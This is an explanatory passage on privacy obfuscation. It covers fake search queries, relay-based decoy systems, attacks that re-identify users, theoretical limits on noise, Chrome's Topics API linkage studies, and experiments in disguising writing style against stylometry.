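The attacker scores each query against the user's history, using the same measure as for hidden senders. If he doesn't know which feeds the software takes its fake queries from, he treats every query that scores above 0.5 as real. If he does know, he generates his own fakes from the same feeds and stores them as the profile of an imaginary user. He then treats a query as real only if it is closer to the real user's history than to that profile.

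The table compares both versions with the 2010 approach, which the researchers rebuilt and ran on the same data. Recall for the two classifiers is calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Attack | Real queries found (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SimAttack, feeds unknown | 36.8% | 62.4% |
| SimAttack, feeds known | 45.3% | 87.1% |
| Support vector machine, feeds known | about 46% | 77.8% |
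| Logistic regression, feeds known | about 50% | 29.8% |

This doesn't settle the dispute over the redesign. The researchers wrote their own version of TrackMeNot, which only takes words from headlines and doesn't learn from results pages or match the user's topics. The real searches also dated from 2006 and the headlines from 2014. Although 85.6% of the words in the fakes appeared somewhere in the AOL logs, a query about the news of 2014 is unlikely to resemble anything one person searched for in 2006. A real user reads the same news the software draws on, so some of her queries would look more like its fakes.

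However, the attack doesn't use everything the attacker knows. It classifies a query that matches neither the user's history nor the feeds as fake, even though a program that only copies headlines could hardly have produced it. If Ana searches for "fibromyalgia" for the first time and no recent headline contains the word, a better attacker would conclude that she typed it. That inference is less safe against the real TrackMeNot, which also picks up words from results pages.

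### Why more fakes don't hide more queries

Sending fake queries more often did not hide more of the real ones in two studies. When Petit's team varied the rate from one fake an hour to 60, the share of real queries found stayed at 36.8% when the attacker didn't know the feeds and 45.3% when the attacker did. Peddinti and Saxena had seen the same with one user, whose real queries logistic regression found 56.25% of the time (probably nine out of 16) at every rate from ten an hour to ten a minute.

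This is because these attacks score each query separately. The score for "marathon knee brace" depends on the query itself and on Ana's history, which the engine stored before she installed the software. Sending another thousand fakes changes neither, so the score stays above the threshold.

Each extra fake does give the attacker another chance to make a mistake, so precision falls. At 60 fakes an hour and with the feeds unknown, a precision of 62.4% means that he wrongly accepts 0.60 fakes for every real query he finds. With the feeds known, he accepts 0.15. If the fakes are all of the same sort, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of fakes, so at n fakes an hour

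precision = 1 / (1 + b × n/60)

where b is 0.60 or 0.15. The table applies this formula to other rates. It agrees with the one result that the researchers put into words, a precision of almost 100% at one fake an hour.

| Fakes per hour | Precision, feeds unknown | Precision, feeds known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 98% |
| 30 | 77% | 93% |
| 60 (measured) | 62% | 87% |
| 600 (the maximum) | 14% | 40% |

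At the maximum setting, the user would send almost 150,000 fake queries a month, and most of the queries the attacker flagged as real would be fake. The attacker could raise the threshold to flag fewer fakes, but would then find fewer real queries. So more noise does make the attack less accurate, but the user has to send a huge number of fakes to get much protection.

Better fakes would help more than extra ones, because they would raise b. A shorter history also helps the user. With only a twentieth of each person's past searches, SimAttack found 12.6% of the real queries when it wasn't given the feeds and 15.3% when it was. Someone who installs TrackMeNot on a new account is therefore much better protected at first than someone with ten years of past searches. The experiments don't show what happens after several years of use, when the engine's only history without fakes is old.

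### GooPIR's one-in-eight claim

GooPIR joins a user's real query with fake ones. SimAttack compares each of these queries with the user's history and picks the closest as the real one. It picks none if no query shares a word with that history. Petit's team used the AOL logs as GooPIR's dictionary, so the fake queries contained words people had searched for.

| Fakes per query | Random guess | Real query found | Fake chosen | No choice |
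|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.2% | 8.4% | 31.4% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 50.6% | 29.2% | 20.2% |

With one fake query, the attack succeeds only slightly more often than a coin toss because it doesn't guess when it has no evidence. Guessing at random in those cases would raise its success rate to about 76%. With seven fakes, the rate with guessing would be about 53%, over four times what GooPIR's designers promised. Without guessing, going from one fake to seven protected fewer than ten more queries in every hundred.

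These results also imply that at least 60% of the queries share a word with the user's history, which is more than the 53% limit worked out earlier for hidden senders. That limit assumed that, of the queries missed with a single guess, 74.8% were impossible to link to the user. If the 74.8% instead applies to the queries missed when the test allowed ten suspects, the limit rises to about 65%, which fits both results.

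Unlike TrackMeNot's fakes, GooPIR's lower recall, because the attacker has to pick one query from a fixed group and each added fake might match the user's history better than the real query does. When the attacker has only a twentieth of a user's history, seven fakes cut the attack's success to 19.3%, not far above the 12.5% expected from a random guess.

SimAttack doesn't consider whether a query makes sense. GooPIR picks each word separately by frequency, so most of its longer fake queries are nonsense. For example, it might hide a search for "knee brace" among fakes like "lemon senate". A language model could probably use this difference to pick out many real queries without any search history, although none of these experiments tested this.

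### Linking queries to each other

The attacker can compare the new queries with one another as well as with an old history. Gervais and colleagues used the linkage function described earlier to compare new queries this way and measure what remains exposed after noise is added.

Suppose Ana's log for one evening contains "knee brace size", "senate budget vote", "patella strap running", "storm warning coast" and "knee brace returns". A linkage function would probably give high scores to the pairs about knees and low scores to the pairs that mix knees with politics or weather. The attacker could then group the queries that score highly together, which would separate the knee queries from the two about politics and weather. He still wouldn't know which were real, but he would have a few groups to judge instead of hundreds of separate queries. If he could confirm one query in a group, for example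 because Ana clicked on a result and bought something, the rest of the group would probably be hers too.

This matters most for users without a long history. SimAttack handles them badly, but an attacker can train a linkage function on other people's data. The attack also uses the fact that people often search several times for the same thing, a habit that random fakes don't copy. GooPIR has the same weakness. If Ana searches for "knee brace" and then "knee brace size", and the software picks new fakes each time, only her own words will appear in both searches.

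TrackMeNot's burst mode imitates real searching by sending related queries in a row. To be convincing, the fake bursts would have to develop as a person's searches do, for example from a symptom to a product to a shop. But TrackMeNot makes each burst by dropping words from a single query, so the queries look like variations on a headline.

*OB-PWS*, a 2012 study, analysed six systems that hide real searches among dummy queries and found vulnerabilities in their designs.

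### Adding noise to a hidden sender

Users could both add fake queries and hide who is sending them if each method alone fails for a large share of queries. Petit's team tested this combination by sending the output of TrackMeNot and GooPIR through an anonymous relay with 100 users.

| Protection | Real queries linked to the right person | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sender only | 36.7% | 42.9% |
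| With TrackMeNot, feeds unknown | 20.5% | 40.7% |
| With TrackMeNot, feeds known | 35.4% | 14.7% |
| With GooPIR, seven fakes | 27.6% | not given |

When the attacker knows the feeds, TrackMeNot barely reduces the number of queries he links, but most of his matches are wrong if he doesn't know the account. The attack made 0.15 mistakes for every real query it found when it knew the account, and 5.8 when it didn't. The main reason is that, without the account, a fake query can resemble any of 100 people's histories instead of just one.

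The researchers called combining TrackMeNot with Tor satisfactory if the software sends enough fake queries, but noted the extra traffic. For their 100 users, it sent about 1.5 million fake queries in a month. Search engines already ask many Tor users to prove that they are human, and automatic queries from the same relays would probably make these checks more frequent.

### Decoys that other people typed

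Three later systems combine fake queries with a relay. PEAS, from 2015, uses two servers. The user encrypts her query so that the first server can see who she is but can't read the query, while the second can read it but can't see who sent it. The search engine receives the real query joined by OR to fakes, as in GooPIR. PEAS, however, builds its fakes from words that often appeared together in past users' queries, so it might produce "lemon cake" but probably not "lemon senate". The protection depends on the two servers not sharing their information.

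Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and colleagues (2017), in *X-SEARCH*, compared such fakes with the AOL logs and found that almost none of them had ever appeared there as a whole query. An attacker could use that to tell them from real queries. Their own system, X-Search, stores recent queries from all its users and joins each new query to a few of these, chosen at random, instead of inventing fakes.

The proxy that does this runs inside an enclave, a sealed area of an Intel processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The user's software first checks that the enclave is genuine and runs the right program, then sends it the encrypted query. The enclave adds the decoys, sends the search and removes results that match a decoy better than they match the real query. It has about 90 megabytes of protected memory, enough to store over a million past queries.

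The researchers ran SimAttack on the 100 most active AOL users. An attack succeeded only if it picked both the real query and the right person.

| Fakes per query | PEAS | X-Search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hidden sender only) | almost 40% | almost 40% |
| 1 | almost 20% | 16% |

Adding more fakes reduced the re-identification rate further for both systems, and with seven fakes, X-Search did 35% better than PEAS. Real queries make good decoys because each one matches some user's history. If Ana's query "marathon knee brace" is sent joined to Ben's old query "chess openings for black", the first matches Ana's history and the second matches Ben's, so either could plausibly be the sender. A meaningless fake matches nobody well, so the attacker can easily discard it.

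Adding decoys makes the search results somewhat worse. With two decoys, X-Search returned just over 80% of the results a direct search would have given, and a little under 20% of the results the user saw belonged to the decoys. Bing's OR operator worked only for single words, so for the test the researchers sent each query separately and merged the results themselves.

*CYCLOSA* (Pires, Goltzsche and colleagues, 2018) removed both the OR and the central proxy. Each user installs a browser extension that also relays other users' queries, so no single machine sends enough searches to trigger the search engine's limits on automated searches. The extension sends the real query through one user's computer and each decoy through a different one. It discards the decoys' results, so the user sees the same results as in a direct search.

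CYCLOSA also varies the number of decoys per query. Users choose which topics they consider sensitive from a list such as health, politics, sex and religion, and a query on one of those topics gets the maximum number. For any other query, the extension scores its similarity to the user's past searches, much as SimAttack would, and adds more decoys the more similar they are. This saves a lot of traffic, because paid volunteers judged only 15.74% of the 10,000 test queries they labelled to be on sensitive topics.

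Pires and colleagues report that SimAttack re-identified only 4% of queries. That isn't directly comparable with the 16% for X-Search, because they used 198 users instead of 100 and had the attack name a user only when the score was above 0.5. They also define the rate as a share of all queries sent to the search engine, while the X-Search rate is a share of real queries only. If their total includes decoys, the share of real queries re-identified would be higher, reaching 32% with seven decoys for every real query.

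Even with a 4% success rate, the attacker would probably link at least one of a heavy searcher's next 50 queries correctly, but would have trouble telling that match from the wrong ones.

### The weakness of recycled queries

If a decoy reuses an earlier query, the search engine can find it in its log. For example, if X-Search sends "chess openings for black OR sourdough starter" on Monday and "sourdough starter OR marathon knee brace" on Tuesday, "sourdough starter" has already come through the proxy, so Tuesday's new query must be "marathon knee brace".

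Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the search engine could recognise a real query the first time it arrives, but say the relay still hides who sent it. That is true, but the user is then protected only by the hidden sender, and SimAttack linked almost 40% of queries when that was the only protection. Common searches such as "weather" are safer because many people repeat them, but the rare searches that do most to identify a person are usually new. Neither study tested an attacker who checks for repeats, so the 16% and 4% figures may not hold against an engine that knows how the system works.

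A proxy could make the trick harder by using decoys that had never reached that engine, perhaps from people who search elsewhere, or by holding back some real queries and sending them later as new decoys. The first method needs a steady supply of other people's searches, and the second would slow some searches down. Neither system uses either method, although CYCLOSA fills its empty list with popular Google queries when a user first starts it.

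A search engine can store a user's searches and try to pick out the real ones years later with a better method. Houssiau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Web Privacy* that once somebody breaks an obfuscation tool, all the past queries it hid can be recovered.

Reusing real queries also affects the people who first typed them. If Thelma Arnold had used X-Search to look up relatives by name, the proxy could have repeatedly sent those names to the search engine, combined with strangers' searches. CYCLOSA sends searches from other users' computers, so a stranger's search about a serious illness or something illegal may come from Ben's network address. An engine that doesn't recognise CYCLOSA might then add that search to Ben's profile.

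Both systems also depend on Intel's enclaves, and both studies assume that the hardware has no bugs. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as which parts of memory a program uses. Researchers had already published such attacks on these enclaves. If one worked against an X-Search proxy, whoever ran the machine could read the queries and the addresses they came from, which is more than the operator of a single Tor relay normally learns. A leak at one CYCLOSA user's computer would expose less, because each query goes through a different computer.

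The privacy tests of X-Search and CYCLOSA also call for caution because SimAttack was the only attack they used. Sonia Ben Mokhtar and Antoine Boutet co-wrote the papers on SimAttack and both defences, so much the same group designed the attack and the systems that did well against it. SimAttack compares words, takes one query at a time and doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who compared meanings, grouped related searches or looked for repeats could do better, and a search engine has the data to do all three.

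### Changing the real query

Software can also alter the real query instead of hiding it among fake ones. *Words Blending Boxes. Obfuscating Queries in Information Retrieval using Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the example of replacing "throat cancer" with two separate searches, "neck" and "tumour", and combining the results. The search engine never receives the sensitive query, so it can't pick it out. The results are worse, but according to the paper, some users will accept that in exchange for strong privacy.

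An engine that receives "neck" and "tumour" from the same account within a second can still guess what the user wanted to know. Splitting a query works better if the parts go through different relays, or if several possible illnesses fit them. An earlier tool of this type, Query Scrambler, replaced each query with more general ones, but its results were much less accurate than those of a direct search, according to *SimAttack*.

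*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) presents its method as a heuristic, a practical rule without a guarantee. PromptEmbad (2026), a chatbot defence, puts the real text and the noise in the same request, as GooPIR does.

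## Can any noise scheme guarantee privacy?

When an attack breaks one version of a tool, its developers can reply, as TrackMeNot's did, that the next version will do better. Houssiau et al. therefore asked how well the best possible fake queries could hide a real one from the best possible attacker.

In their model, the software sends a block of N different queries whenever the user searches. One is hers, exactly as she typed it, and the rest are fake. GooPIR works roughly like this. The attacker may be the search engine or anyone else who sees the block. He knows N and how the software works, since anyone can download and study it. He also knows how likely she is to type any given query. He has unlimited computing power, but he can only read the block, not interfere with the software.

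### Three games

Houssiau et al. define privacy through three games. In each, the attacker sees one block and has to guess something. The tool's score is the probability that the best possible attacker guesses right, so a low score is good for the user.

In the indistinguishability game, the attacker has to pick out the one real query among N queries. Suppose Ana searches for "hiking in Sardinia" and the software adds "lemon senate" and "violin harbour". The attacker wins easily, because nobody searches for those. He would find it much harder if the fakes were "cheap printer ink" and "chess openings for black", provided that Ana might well search for either. No software can reduce his chance of winning below 1/N, because he can always pick at random. If he can do no better than that, the software has perfect indistinguishability.

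In the coverage game, the attacker only has to name the topic. Software that surrounds Ana's search with misspelled copies hides which version she typed, but anyone can see that she wants to go hiking in Sardinia. Formally, a topic is the set of all queries within a chosen distance of a central query, where distance measures how much two queries differ in meaning.

In the imprecision game, the attacker already knows the topic and has to find the query. If Ana's search went out with fake searches for printer ink and chess openings, and he later learns that she was planning a trip to Europe, he can pick out the real one. Knowing this would not help him if the fakes had been "Lisbon hotels" and "Alpine rail pass". Earlier designers had used versions of the other two requirements, but imprecision was new. It matters because a search engine's operator can store a block for years and learn the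 topic later.

A tool that fails the first game also fails the other two. An attacker who can pick out the real query can also read its topic, and knowing the topic in advance can't make him worse at finding the query. SimAttack picked out the real query from GooPIR's blocks of eight about half the time, so an attacker could learn the topic at least that often.

### The trade-off

Even a tool with perfect indistinguishability can't do well at both of the other games. Houssiau et al. proved that

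(chance of guessing the topic) × (chance of finding the query once the topic is known) ≥ 1/N

The proof starts from the fact that, with perfect indistinguishability, every query in the block is equally likely to be the real one. An attacker's best guess at the topic is therefore the one with the most queries. If four queries out of ten are about travel, guessing travel is right 40% of the time. An attacker who already knows that the topic is travel picks one of the four at random and is right 25% of the time. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.25 gives 0.1, which is 1/N for this block of ten. If the real query belongs to a topic with fewer queries, the second attacker has fewer to choose from, and the product is higher.

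The number of queries on a topic, k, varies from block to block, so the proof has to use averages. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/k is at least 1 divided by the average of k, so this variation can only help the attacker.

With N = 10, the theorem gives these limits:

| Chance of guessing the topic | Lowest possible chance of finding the query once the topic is known |
|---|---|
| 10% (perfect coverage) | 100% |
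| 20% | 50% |
| 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

Perfect coverage requires ten queries on ten different topics, so an attacker who learns the topic always finds the query.

Larger blocks lower both chances, but slowly. The software has to send at least 100 queries for every real one to hold both chances to 10%, and at least 10,000 to hold both to 1%. At the 1% level, somebody who searches ten times a day would send 100,000 queries a day, and search engines limit automated searches.

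### What happened in a toy experiment

Houssiau et al. tested the theorem in a simulation. They scattered a million points at random over a square. Each point represented a query, and nearby points represented queries with similar meanings. The user was equally likely to pick any point. The software chose up to 100 centres, one of them near the real query, and placed nine fakes at random around them. A topic was a circle with a radius of 5% of the square's side. The researchers generated 10,000 blocks for each combination of settings and ran the best possible attackers on them.

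Using more centres made the topic harder to guess and the query easier to find, as the theorem predicts. But the software usually fell clearly short of the theorem's limit, especially when it hid the topic well. It came closest to the limit when it put all the fakes in one tight cluster around the real query, which reveals the topic completely.

A rough calculation from their settings shows where the gap comes from. (The middle row assumes that no two clusters overlap.)

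| Where the fakes go | Topic guessed | Query found once topic is known | Lowest the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tight cluster | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Five tight clusters | 38% | 45% | 27% |
| Anywhere in the square | 18% | 97% | 55% |

To reach the limit with five topics, every block of ten queries would need exactly two on each topic. When the fakes are spread over the topics at random, the largest cluster has 3.8 queries on average, which helps an attacker who is guessing the topic. The real query is often in a smaller cluster, where fewer fakes share its topic. If the fakes can go anywhere, two of the ten queries are usually close enough to share a topic, but the real query is nearly always alone in its topic.

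Software could distribute its fakes more evenly than this. With real searches, it would also need a reliable measure of meaning and a good model of what the user might type. The researchers needed neither because they used random points in a square.

### How far the assumptions reach

A real search engine would not know the user's habits perfectly, so it would do somewhat worse than this attacker. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge because a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. However, their method for making fake searches perfectly indistinguishable from real ones requires the software to know the habits just as precisely. A browser extension would have to estimate them from past searches, and an attacker with a better estimate could use the difference to spot fakes.

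A user's habits also limit how much privacy any tool can provide. If 40% of someone's searches are about football, an attacker who guesses "football" without looking at the block is right 40% of the time, however large N is.

The theorem covers only tools with perfect indistinguishability, which no tool in use has come close to. For other tools, Houssiau et al. conjecture that the product of the two chances is at least the attacker's chance of picking out the real query. If so, when the attacker finds the real query half the time, a tool could at best hold both chances to 71%. The theorem also assumes the attacker learns a topic no broader than the one the software is trying to hide. Learning only that Ana was "planning something" would help him less.

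The model assumes that the block contains the real query unchanged, so it doesn't cover defences that split "throat cancer" into "neck" and "tumour". It also doesn't cover hiding the sender, or tools like TrackMeNot that send fakes whether or not the user is searching. The limit of 1/N would be very low for a tool that sends thousands of fakes for each real query, but classifiers could still recognise many of TrackMeNot's real queries. According to Houssiau et al., one early attack on it needed only the capitalisation of the queries.

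The assumption that most favours the user is that the attacker sees only one query, since repeated searches can reveal the real topic. Suppose Ana searches about her knee three times, and each time the software adds nine new fake searches drawn at random from 100 equally common topics. Even if each block of ten hides its real query perfectly, knees will be the only topic that appears in all three blocks about 93% of the time.

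The software could instead keep the same fake topics going for the whole session. Houssiau et al. suggest treating a whole search task as one item, so that the software hides each real task among fake ones. In theory, their theorems would still apply, but the software would have to invent believable tasks of different lengths. They also suggest a model in which each query depends on the last few, and the attacker also knows those earlier queries.

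Clicks make things worse, because users click only on results they want. If Ana clicks on a shop that sells knee braces, the search engine learns the topic immediately, as in the imprecision game. If her software had hidden the topic by sending nine fake queries on nine other topics, the click would reveal which query was hers. Fake clicks might help, but they would have to resemble her real ones.

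Nobody can calculate the best possible attack on real searches in ordinary language, so developers can't easily check whether a tool meets these definitions. Houssiau et al. propose running a large collection of known attacks on each tool. This shows the least that an attacker could achieve, but a tool that resists all of them may still fail against a new one.

### Earlier tools, and obfuscation as protest

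In *OB-PWS*, Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz found six tools vulnerable, including TrackMeNot, GooPIR and plausibly deniable search. They wanted fake queries that an attacker couldn't tell from real ones, and proposed measuring how often a program for spotting fakes would succeed.

Some of the attacks in Houssiau et al. remove the fake queries, and others correct the user's profile without identifying which queries are fake. For example, suppose an attacker knows that half of a user's queries are fake and that the software spreads the fakes evenly over ten topics. If 35% of all the queries are about health, the fakes account for 5 percentage points and her own queries for the other 30. Since her own queries are half of the total, 60% of them are about health.

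*OB-PWS* only outlined its attacks, but later work by Petit's team and others showed that some of them succeed in practice. Houssiau et al. also checked the published tools against three requirements of their own. Some theoretical designs provably meet one of the requirements, but the researchers warn that a working version would probably protect users less. They found no earlier tool that considered what an attacker might learn from other sources.

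In 2009, TrackMeNot's creators presented it as a way for people who want reform to take some control themselves, and called it "a relatively near-term even if imperfect solution". On this view, obfuscation is partly a protest against data collection and doesn't need to defeat a determined search engine. Consistent with this view, obfuscation became more popular after the American telecoms regulator revoked its net neutrality rules in 2017, and independent developers released many new tools.

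Houssiau et al. reject the argument that TrackMeNot is a protest, because its website told users that the software makes it significantly harder to combine their queries into an accurate or identifying profile. Someone who believes this may search for things she would otherwise have kept to herself. The later promise of "reasonable doubt" went beyond protest too, although Toubiana and colleagues also had the more modest aim of discouraging amateurs like those who combed through the AOL file.

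How well the protest argument works depends on the protest's aim. If the aim is to spoil the search engine's data, the fake searches have to be hard to remove, and the same attacks defeat the protest. If the aim is to show how many people object, installing the software does that even if the fakes are easy to remove. Either way, the developers could tell users that the tool may not protect them.

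### Noise built into the browser

A browser can add noise more easily than an extension can, because it controls what websites learn. Google tried this in Chrome with the Topics interface, which it designed to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on every site where the company has a presence. An earlier Google proposal, FLoC, grouped users with similar interests, but the sequence of groups a person belonged to over the weeks could identify her.

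Each week, Chrome assigned the sites a user visited to topics such as "News", from a list of about 350, and picked the user's five most common topics. When a website asked for the user's interests, Chrome gave it one of the five at random, except in 5% of cases, when it gave a random topic from the whole list. Chrome drew independently for each site and gave that site the same answer all week.

The random topics were supposed to make any single answer deniable, but how well that works depends on how common the topic is. If one person in ten has a topic in their top five, a site that sees it can be over 99% sure that it is real. If only one in a thousand does, there is a 43% chance that it is noise.

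Advertisers could also misuse the interface to link a person's visits across sites. Two sites that see the same visitor every week can compare the topics they received and look for matching sequences. In any given week, the two sites get the same topic for that visitor about 18% of the time.

In *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023) proved that differential privacy limits this kind of matching. If a system satisfies its strict form, no attacker can pick out a random user among n people with a probability above e^epsilon / n. For one week of Topics, e^epsilon is about 1,300, because a topic in the user's top five has a 19% chance of appearing and any other has a 0.014% chance. Over two weeks, it is about 1.8 million, so among ten million users the attacker succeeds at most 18% of the time. After three weeks, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

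Much more noise would give a real guarantee. But for an epsilon of 1 per week, about 98% of the topics would have to be random, and advertisers would learn almost nothing from them.

### How many people could sites link?

Without a useful guarantee, researchers had to measure the risk by attacking the system. Carey and colleagues at Google simulated Topics on the browsing histories of ten million Chrome users, whose identities Google had removed, and compared three attacks. The simplest picked the person with the fewest mismatched topics. The second gave more weight to matches on rare topics, as the Netflix attack did with rare films. The third used a learned linkage function, a neural network trained on 20 million other users to judge whether two sequences of topics came from the same person.

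The neural network did best, but only slightly better than the weighted method. Even after eight one-week periods, it linked fewer than 3% of users correctly. A random guess would be right once in ten million times, and 3% of ten million people is 300,000. But the attack named somebody every time, so more than 97% of its answers were wrong.

The study also estimated that two sites' sequences reveal about 1.1 bits per week about each other. Eight weeks therefore provide about 9 of the 23 bits needed to single out one person among ten million. If the rate held, an attacker would have enough for the average user after about five months. The data covered only four weeks, so the eight weekly periods overlapped.

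In *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack*, an independent team (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who waits that long. They used the browsing of 268 volunteers to generate larger populations with similar habits. To remove the noise, each site keeps only the topics it has seen at least twice for each visitor, because any particular random topic has only about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing twice on the same site within 30 weeks. The sites then link two visitors if their remaining topics are identical and nobody else on either site has the same set.

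With 1,000 visitors per site, this attack correctly linked up to 15 to 17% of people after 25 to 30 weeks and wrongly linked fewer than 0.2%, so nearly 99% of its links were correct. Without the filter, it linked fewer than 2%, because each site had collected different random topics. The noise therefore protected people from an attacker who didn't use the filter. Against one who did, it helped mainly because the filter also removed real topics that had appeared only once.

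Jha and colleagues made the attack easier by always choosing a target who was on both sites and visited both every week. They point out that few attackers could watch someone for six months, and that deleting a site's cookies every ten weeks would keep the rate below 2%. But they also made the attack harder by requiring an exact match, and an attacker who counted how often each topic appeared might do better.

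Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, objected that nobody outside Google could check results based on its private data. They simulated a newer version of Topics, with 469 topics, on a public dataset of five weeks of browsing from 2018, shared by 1,207 Germans. Google had changed this version to favour topics that are more useful to advertisers, which also tend to be less common. Every week, at least 93% of the users had a combination of five topics that nobody else in the dataset had. From one week to the next, nearly half or more of the users kept at least three of their five topics.

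Two cooperating sites could correctly link 2% of these people after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, because Google's lead engineer on Topics found a bug in the original simulation.

| Data | People to choose from | Periods observed | Correctly linked | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's private browsing data | 10 million | 8 | under 3% | 0.00001% |
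| Simulated users based on 268 volunteers | 1,000 | 25 to 30 | up to 15–17% | 0.1% |
| 1,207 German volunteers | 1,207 | 3 | 4% | 0.08% |

The results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ so much in the number of people and the length of observation. Google's figure is the best guide to linking people across two very large sites within a couple of months. The smaller tests better reflect the risk for visitors to a small site, or for people in a group the attacker has already narrowed down by time zone and browser.

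### What happened to Topics

Apple, Mozilla and Brave refused to add Topics to their browsers, citing privacy concerns. Google instead cited low adoption when it announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire Topics on Chrome and Android, along with most of the related tools (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google deprecated Topics in Chrome 144, in January 2026, and scheduled its removal for Chrome 150, in July, so current versions of Chrome should no longer have it.

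Some websites kept requesting topics anyway. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites every week and found that about 17% of those where their software could accept cookies were still calling the interface in January 2026. The share was similar in July. They used an older version of Chrome throughout, so the figures show how many sites requested topics, not whether a current browser would return them.

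Chrome will keep third-party cookies, according to Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies*. Grib and colleagues found ordinary third-party cookies on about 70% of the sites where they had accepted cookies. An advertising company that sets such a cookie can recognise the browser on every site that carries its code, so it doesn't need to compare topics for months.

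## Can authors and programmers disguise their style?

An author who wants to hide that she wrote a critical essay has to change the essay itself, and every change risks damaging what she wanted to say. A search engine user can send fake searches with little inconvenience, because only the search engine reads them. Decoy essays would confuse readers, who wouldn't know which one the author meant. They would also leave the real essay unchanged, so an attacker could still compare it with her signed writing. If she wrote the decoys herself, they would give him more samples of her style.

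### Writing differently on purpose

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) paid 45 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to try to disguise their writing style. Each person submitted about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words each. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without any advice on how. In the second, they narrated their day in the third person while imitating Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, after reading a 2,500-word extract. The whole job took about an hour.

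The researchers trained three stylometry programs on the older writing and tested them on groups of 5 to 40 candidate authors. On undisguised samples, one of the best programs identified the right author among 40 about 82% of the time. On the disguised pieces, all three did little or no better than random guessing. Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing with shorter sentences and plainer words.

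When the researchers added McCarthy's writing to the training data, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Brennan and Greenstadt's earlier study, *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, had reported 68 to 91%.

The 2012 experiment had no control group, so it couldn't show how well the programs would have done on new pieces written in the authors' normal styles. One person's old essays often cover similar subjects, so the 82% partly measured topic. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, fixed this with 65 new writers. Everyone described their neighbourhood, and the researchers randomly assigned each writer to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally. They also ran the undisguised essays through Google Translate, into another language and back. The table shows how often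 a program like the best one from 2012 identified the right author.

| | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 49% | 37% | 32% |
| Writer hides her style | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| Writer imitates McCarthy | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| Translation through Japanese | 35% | 24% | 21% |
| Translation through German | 39% | 27% | 24% |
| Random guess | 20% | 10% | 7% |

The program performed poorly even on undisguised essays, so a good part of the fall in accuracy in 2012 probably came from the change of subject. Disguise still helped, because with 15 candidates the program was no more accurate than random guessing at identifying writers who hid their style.

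Hiding one's own style worked better than imitating someone else's in this study, whereas imitation worked better in the 2012 study. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, and the researchers reused the same essays in 1,000 random sets of candidates, so the results could differ noticeably with other writers. Neither study tested the disguises against a language model like those that identified anonymous peer reviewers.

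### Can an attacker spot the disguise?

Disguising a writing style may leave detectable traces. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), trained a classifier to sort texts by 68 writers into normal, imitated and disguised. Its overall F1 score was 96.6%, but most of the texts were normal, so a high overall score was easy to get. A much weaker version scored 89% overall but found only a third of the disguised texts. The best version found 86% of the disguised texts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the normal ones. At those rates, an employer who ran it on 1,000 memos, ten of them disguised, would flag about nine disguised memos and 15 normal ones.

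The classifier may also have learned to recognise the writing task instead of the disguise, since every disguised text described a neighbourhood and every imitation described a day. Afroz and colleagues found that it did equally well without topic words. But when they tested it on winning entries from contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner, it recognised only 57% as imitations. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) reviewed studies of deceptive writing more broadly and concluded that deception leaves no stylistic trace that holds across subjects.

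Disguising one's writing style for months is harder than doing it for 500 words. In 2011, the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus", supposedly by a Syrian woman called Amina Arraf, was found to be the work of Thomas MacMaster, an American man. He had posted as Amina in an online discussion group since 2006, and Afroz and colleagues found that a stylometry program attributed none of those posts to him. But when they gave it the blog and three candidates (MacMaster, his wife, and the Amina persona from the group), it attributed 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster. Their disguise detector flagged only 14% of the blog posts, fewer than would be expected from its error rate alone.

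Detection of the disguise may matter little to a whistleblower, because the recipient of an unsigned letter already knows that its author is hiding. It matters more to someone who imitates a colleague, because signs of disguise would make readers doubt that the colleague wrote the text.

### Rewriting by machine

Software can disguise a text with much less effort, but Brennan and colleagues found that translating a passage into another language and back gave little protection. The accuracy of two of their attribution programs typically fell from about 65% to 50%, and that of the third from 85% to 75%. The old translation software also garbled the meaning. When McCarthy's "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever" was translated through German and Japanese and back into English, the result began with "You are dead".

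Translation software has improved since then. In the 2026 replication it protected writers nearly as well as imitation did. Drastic changes of meaning were rare but still occurred, especially where the author had made a mistake. One writer's "footbal" became "foot bales". Other errors, such as "optomistic", remained after translation and could give away anyone who habitually misspells that word. Wang and colleagues add that a whistleblower shouldn't use an online translator at all, since it sends the text to a company and leaves traces on the network.

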